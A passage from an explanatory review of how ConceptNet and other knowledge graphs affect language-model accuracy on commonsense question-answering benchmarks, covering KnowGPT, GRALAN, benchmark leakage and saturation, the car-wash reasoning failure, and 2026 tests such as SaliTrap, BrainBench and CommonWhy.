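Even T5's gain is less impressive than it looks, because the method mostly passed some of GPT-3's ability to a weaker model. GPT-3's direct answers helped T5 more than its statements did, and GPT-3 got 71.58% when it answered the questions itself after a few examples. In one published example, a woman helps at a senior center, and the question asks what this brought her. The answering model chose "feel better" until it was given the statement that people who help others are usually happier, and then it chose "happiness", the official answer. Both options are reasonable, so the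 statement may have helped here by containing nearly the same word as the official answer.

Liu and colleagues didn't test retrieved ConceptNet triples on CommonsenseQA, so the comparison has to be made across papers. KEAR, the 2021 system that added triples as text, gained 2.1 points from them on the same validation questions. Its language model started at 84.6%, close to UnifiedQA's 85.18%. Retrieved triples added about two points, while generated statements added almost nothing. But KEAR was trained with triples in its input, whereas UnifiedQA's training didn't include generated statements. KEAR's triples could also reveal which option the question writers had invented, a clue that GPT-3's statements don't contain.

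Results on the other question sets also suggest that retrieval does best when the questions were written from the facts being retrieved. Each science question in QASC comes with the facts used to write it. Retrieving those facts raised T5's accuracy from 48.16% to 76.89%, while generated statements raised it to 58.32%. NumerSense, which asks for missing numbers such as how many legs an animal has, was not written from a set of facts. Retrieving sentences from Wikipedia and a collection of general facts added about one point on the full test, while generated statements added more than eight.

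### How KnowGPT picks and words its triples

By 2023 many of the strongest language models ran only on their owners' servers, so outside researchers could not attach a graph network to them or adjust their weights. They could still put triples in the prompt. In *KnowGPT*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained a program to decide which triples to include and how to word them.

The program looks for paths through ConceptNet from the concepts in the question to the concepts in the answer options. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means trying many moves and keeping those that earn high rewards. From its current concept, it picks a neighbouring concept, moves there, and repeats. Three things earn rewards:

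- reaching the target concept within a set number of moves, which earns +1 (failing costs 1)
- staying on topic, measured by how similar the path's vector is to the question's vector
- being short, with a reward of $1/|P|$ for a path of $|P|$ edges

As a fallback, the program can use a fixed procedure close to QA-GNN's, which retrieves the 200 most relevant concepts and the edges among them.

The system then words the facts in one of three ways. For the earlier question about where a child sits at a desk, the path runs from *child* to *classroom* to *schoolroom*. The system can list the raw triples, (child, AtLocation, classroom) and (classroom, Synonym, schoolroom). It can put them into ordinary sentences, such as "Children are found in classrooms, which are also called schoolrooms". Or it can have the language model write a description organised around the best-connected concept, here *classroom*.

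Two ways of finding facts and three ways of wording them give six combinations. KnowGPT chooses one for each question with a method called a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler deciding which slot machine to play. It picks the combination $i$ with the highest value of

$$E_i = c\cdot\alpha_i + \beta_i$$

Here $c$ is the question's vector and $\alpha_i$ is a list of learned numbers, so the first term estimates how well combination $i$ works on questions like this one. The second term, $\beta_i$, is a bonus for combinations the program has seldom tried on such questions. The program learns $\alpha_i$ by checking whether the language model answered each training question correctly.

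### KnowGPT's scores with and without ConceptNet

Every row but the last uses GPT-3.5. The test sets are the 1,241 in-house questions of CommonsenseQA and the 500 test questions of OpenBookQA.

| Text given to the model | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 71.0% | 60.0% |
| Fixed recipe, as triples | 70.1% | 83.2% |
| Fixed recipe, as sentences | 73.9% | 86.5% |
| Fixed recipe, as a description | 71.5% | 87.1% |
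| Learned paths, as triples | 76.9% | 85.3% |
| Learned paths, as sentences | 80.0% | 88.9% |
| Learned paths, as a description | 79.3% | 90.6% |
| KnowGPT, choosing a combination for each question | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4, question only | 78.6% | 91.0% |

On CommonsenseQA, the choice of facts mattered far more than having access to the graph. The fixed recipe changed GPT-3.5's score by −0.9 to +2.9 points, while the learned paths raised it by 5.9 to 9.0 points.

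The model and the test questions are the same with and without the graph, but KnowGPT's path finder and bandit learned from thousands of training questions, and the bandit also used the correct answers. GPT-3.5 alone got no training and no worked examples. A fairer baseline would give GPT-3.5 some training questions with their answers, and a good control would give it equally long paths from a scrambled graph. The main comparison has neither, so the 10.8-point gain is the effect of KnowGPT as a whole and can't all be credited to ConceptNet's facts.

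The invented option could also explain part of KnowGPT's gain. If no short path leads to that option, the prompt will contain nothing about it. By the earlier rough formula for this leak, a system at 71.0% that always ruled out the invented option would rise to about 76.5%, which is roughly half of KnowGPT's gain. Learned paths written as sentences score 3.5 points above that level, so the leak probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

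The OpenBookQA result is harder to believe. Adding raw triples, the crudest form of text, raised GPT-3.5's score by 23 points there but slightly lowered it on CommonsenseQA, whose questions were written from ConceptNet. GPT-3.5's OpenBookQA baseline looks too low. In the same comparison, Llama 3, a much smaller open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 73.0% on OpenBookQA without a graph, 13 points above GPT-3.5, while the two were nearly level on CommonsenseQA. A problem with the prompt, or with how the program read GPT-3.5's answers, could produce this pattern, though nothing in the results confirms it.

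Zhang and colleagues built KnowGPT only on GPT-3.5, so their results don't show whether ConceptNet would help GPT-4. Without the graph, GPT-4 trailed KnowGPT by 40 questions on CommonsenseQA and seven on OpenBookQA.

They also argue that different kinds of questions need the facts worded differently. Raw triples did best on simple CommonsenseQA questions (94.12%), sentences on questions that need several steps (82.98%), and descriptions on questions about a whole network of facts (78.95%). These percentages fit a sample of 100 questions, with 34, 47 and 19 in the three groups. If that is right, raw triples got 75 of the 100 correct, sentences 78 and descriptions 77. In the last group, descriptions got 15 right and the other two wordings got eight or nine, but that group has only 19 questions.

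### ConceptNet and a smaller open model

A second set of results, on OpenBookQA, points the other way. *The Graph Language* (Pirrò, 2026) compares several ways of giving ConceptNet to FLAN-T5-XXL, an open Google model with 11 billion parameters. Pirrò's system, GRALAN, leaves the language model unchanged and trains a separate network to turn a subgraph into vectors, which the model takes as input alongside the words of the question. LoRA, one of the other methods, is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains only a small set of numbers.

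| Method | OpenBookQA | RiddleSense | ARC (science exams) | Physical IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 76.80% | 61.37% | 68.93% | 56.58% |
| Nearby triples pasted into the prompt | 60.00% | 47.65% | 56.65% | 51.69% |
| Triples up to two edges away pasted in | 60.60% | 48.43% | 57.25% | 53.21% |
| LoRA, no graph | 88.60% | 74.90% | 78.54% | 65.61% |
| LoRA with Q-KGR, a trained graph method | 90.00% | 80.98% | 79.78% | 90.08% |
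| GRALAN | 89.87% | 81.03% | 80.56% | 89.65% |

Pasting triples into the prompt lowered the model's OpenBookQA score by almost 17 points, whereas it had raised GPT-3.5's score on the same test by at least 23. A stronger model might be better at ignoring irrelevant triples, but that would explain only a smaller loss and not a large gain. Neither number is a good guide to the effect of pasting triples until someone tests both methods on both models.

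The trained methods give better evidence that the graph is still useful in small models, and the right baseline for them is LoRA without a graph. The best graph method beat that baseline by 1.4 points on OpenBookQA (seven questions) and 2.0 on ARC. It gained more on RiddleSense, 6.1 points, but ConceptNet links the riddles in that dataset to many wrong options and few right ones, so a trained network could learn to prefer options without a link.

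The 24-point jump on Physical IQA is out of line with the other results. RoBERTa-large, a model about 30 times smaller, got 79.2% there after ordinary training, so 65.61% for a fine-tuned FLAN-T5-XXL suggests a problem with the baseline. GRALAN is also designed to answer a question by picking a concept from the subgraph, but Physical IQA's options are whole instructions, such as rubbing a particular sheet on a shower door, and ConceptNet has no nodes for most of them.

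### CommonsenseQA after the human score

The best CommonsenseQA score for 2025 or 2026 is hard to name because papers use two different test sets, the official leaderboard no longer accepts systems that use ConceptNet, and recent work on the strongest models mostly uses newer tests. KEAR's 89.4% from 2021 remains a useful marker because it roughly matches the human score of 88.9%.

A strong model that has not been trained on CommonsenseQA can score below a weaker one that has. GPT-4 got 77.6% on the 1,221 validation questions in the KnowGPT comparison. DeBERTaV3-large, the much smaller model in the KEAR experiments, got 84.6% on the same questions after fine-tuning. DeBERTa's higher score is not good evidence that it has more common sense, because it could learn from thousands of practice questions, mostly by the same ten writers, which of several acceptable answers is marked correct.

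This makes any new record hard to interpret. A majority vote of five people disagreed with the key on about 11% of questions, and the key is wrong on some of those. A model that scored 95% would agree with the key more often than that vote did. It might have learned the question writers' habits or been trained on the questions themselves, since most of them have been public with their answers for years.

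*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) covers 52 tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used in their official reports on new models. After 2023 the three companies adopted many new tests of mathematics, programming and tool use, but no new ones of commonsense reasoning. None of the three had used CommonsenseQA 2.0 or CommonGen. Companies tend to drop a test from their reports once their models score highly on it, which suggests that CommonsenseQA stopped being useful to them some time ago, though academic papers still use it.

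Deveci and Ataman count a test as solved when any model reaches 80%, and most of the commonsense and logic tests met that standard. They also found that scores often fall when a harder test of the same skill appears. This happened with everyday reasoning in 2026.

### Whether to walk to the car wash

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (February 2026), Jo asked language models whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Every major model Jo tried recommended walking.

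*The Model Says Walk* (2026) examines how this happens in seven open models by comparing the probabilities each gives to "walk" and "drive". Six of them preferred walking in all six wordings of the question. Across this and two similar scenarios, those six got a combined 9 of 108 prompts right, while the seventh, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, got 16 of 18.

The researchers then varied the distance and compared the results with a question about visiting a coffee shop, where distance is a good reason to walk or drive. The two curves had nearly the same shape, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. Removing or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving. The models were apparently treating the car wash like any other short trip.

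Jo ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times under each of six prompts. The model was never right when given only the question. Adding details about the person's car, including where it was parked, raised its accuracy to 30%. An instruction to set out the situation and the task before answering raised it to 85%, and the two together raised it to 95%. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With that instruction alone, the model was right in all 100 runs. When the researchers put the same instruction inside a long prompt of the kind companies use in products, the model was right in none of 20 runs with one such prompt and in 30% of runs with another.

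One question with a few dozen runs can't measure everyday reasoning in general, and a question this famous soon appears in training data. Three larger tests from 2026 are more informative.

### Three larger tests from 2026

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 questions of the same kind. Each one asks for a plan or a calculation that rests on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a lighter 50 metres under water, or paying with a photograph of banknotes. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't carry on with the task.

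*BrainBench* (2026) sorts a wider range of trick questions into categories, including hidden physical constraints and misleading framing. GPT-4o scored 0% on hidden physical constraints but 87% on questions about scale and growth.

Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner (2026), in *CommonWhy*, wrote 15,000 "why" questions about real people, places and events. One asks why An Chang-ok could not have voted for Choi Kyu-hah as president of South Korea. Acceptable answers include that An was born in 2003 and Choi took office in 1979. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response matched an accepted answer.

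| Test | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SaliTrap, July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 45.5% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 41.2% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4% |
| BrainBench, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, with extra thinking | 80.3% |
| | GPT-5.4, with extra thinking | 74.0% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 70.7% |
| | GPT-4o | 39.7% |
| CommonWhy, 2026 | OpenAI o3 | 68–69% |
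| | GPT-5.1 | 57–60% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41–42% |

The companies have since released stronger models, so these results don't show the limits of models in late 2026. On BrainBench, newer models did far better than GPT-4o, which was released in 2024.

SaliTrap scores are low partly because its makers rewrote questions that a strong model answered correctly and kept those it got wrong. They state that the set is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use. GPT-5.4 scored 41.2% on SaliTrap and 70.7% on BrainBench, and both scores depend on how the questions were chosen.

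CommonWhy probably underestimates the models a little, because a true explanation that the annotators did not list counts as wrong. The annotators had to agree on every accepted answer, which keeps the list short.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models hold the needed facts but fail to apply them, since the models could usually supply the facts when asked about them without the surrounding task. This evidence is limited because the follow-up covered cases in which a model had noticed the problem and gone ahead anyway, which already showed that it held the fact. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the problem but went ahead on 13.5% of the questions. On another 31.1% it carried out the task without objecting, and the follow-up provides little evidence about those.

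### Whether a triple would have supplied the missing step

For each of these failures, the table gives the closest triple that ConceptNet's relations allow, whether or not the graph contains it.

| Question | Missing step | Closest triple | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk or drive to the car wash | The car has to be there | (use car wash, HasPrerequisite, bring car) | Nothing |
| Carry water in a slotted spoon | Water runs out through the slots | (slotted spoon, NotCapableOf, hold water) | Nothing |
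| Pay with a photograph of banknotes | Shops accept only real money | (photograph of money, NotUsedFor, pay) | Nothing |
| Fill a battery-powered car at a petrol station | It can't use petrol | (electric car, NotCapableOf, run on petrol) | The difference between battery cars and hybrids |
| Light a lighter 50 metres under water | The flame has no air | (fire, HasPrerequisite, oxygen) | That a lighter under water has no air |
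| Buy umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain | An action can't change the past | None | Any way to place events in time |
| Vote for a president who took office in 1979 | The voter was born in 2003 | (vote, HasPrerequisite, be alive) | Both dates, and the comparison |

Three of the seven fit completely, but a program would still have to find the right triple. A search that starts from "car", "walk", "drive" and "car wash" will return many edges, most of them about cars and walking in general. Two of the three complete triples are also negative facts, and ConceptNet has few of those.

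Jo's experiment comes closest to testing whether supplying facts would be enough. With facts about the car added to the prompt, the model answered correctly in 6 of 20 runs. When it had to state the task first, with no added facts, it answered correctly in 17 of 20. A triple about bringing the car would be more directly relevant than the details Jo supplied, so it might work better. But if a model already has the fact, telling it to check what the task requires takes less work than building a graph, and it also works on questions that no volunteer thought of.

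CommonWhy tests the opposite case, in which Toroghi and colleagues made sure that Wikidata contains every particular fact the questions need. They tried two methods that combine a language model with Wikidata. One has GPT-5.1 draft its claims and then corrects them against the graph. On questions about obscure people and things, it scored 56.22%, compared with 57.09% for GPT-5.1 alone. On questions about better-known ones, it scored 62.33%, compared with 60.49% for GPT-5.1 alone. The other method turns each question into a formal database query. It scored about 20%, since a query can look up a date of birth but cannot explain why that date matters.

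So complete coverage of the facts changed scores by −0.9 to +1.8 points. This result applies to these two methods, which were designed mainly for looking up facts. A more direct experiment would put the relevant Wikidata triples supplied with each question into GPT-5.1's prompt.

For CommonWhy, Toroghi and colleagues used a language model to write general everyday rules, which ConceptNet's volunteers had set out to collect. They had GPT-5.1 write the rules, such as who needs a visa to attend an event, and two people checked each one. They took only the particular facts from a graph, because language models make more mistakes about those.

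### Present uses of the graph

The results for FLAN-T5-XXL are the clearest recent case for using ConceptNet to answer questions. They suggest that ConceptNet raises a small, fine-tunable model's score on science questions by a point or two. A small model with a graph can also cost less than a large model without one. On a set of medical exam questions, KnowGPT scored 78.1% for \$6.64, while GPT-4 alone scored 76.3% for \$29.77. That experiment used a medical graph and 2023 prices, and cheap models have improved a lot since.

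Checking answers against a graph works best for facts with one right value, such as dates. ConceptNet is poorly suited to this, because its everyday facts have exceptions and a missing edge doesn't mean a statement is false. The CommonWhy result is discouraging even for Wikidata, whose facts are much easier to check.

A graph can also make a system's steps visible. The September 2026 paper on judging whether one sentence follows from another uses ConceptNet 5.7 so that a reader can follow the edges that link the two sentences. Those edges show how the system reached its answer only if they determine that answer. Raters who examined the paths that MHGRN weighted most heavily found few of them useful.

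Language models learn less from languages with little written text, and ConceptNet may only partly make up for this because its everyday facts are also concentrated in English. In most other languages it offers mainly Wiktionary's links between words. These links can connect a local word to an English concept and its triples, but those everyday facts, and the assumptions behind them, come from English-speaking volunteers.
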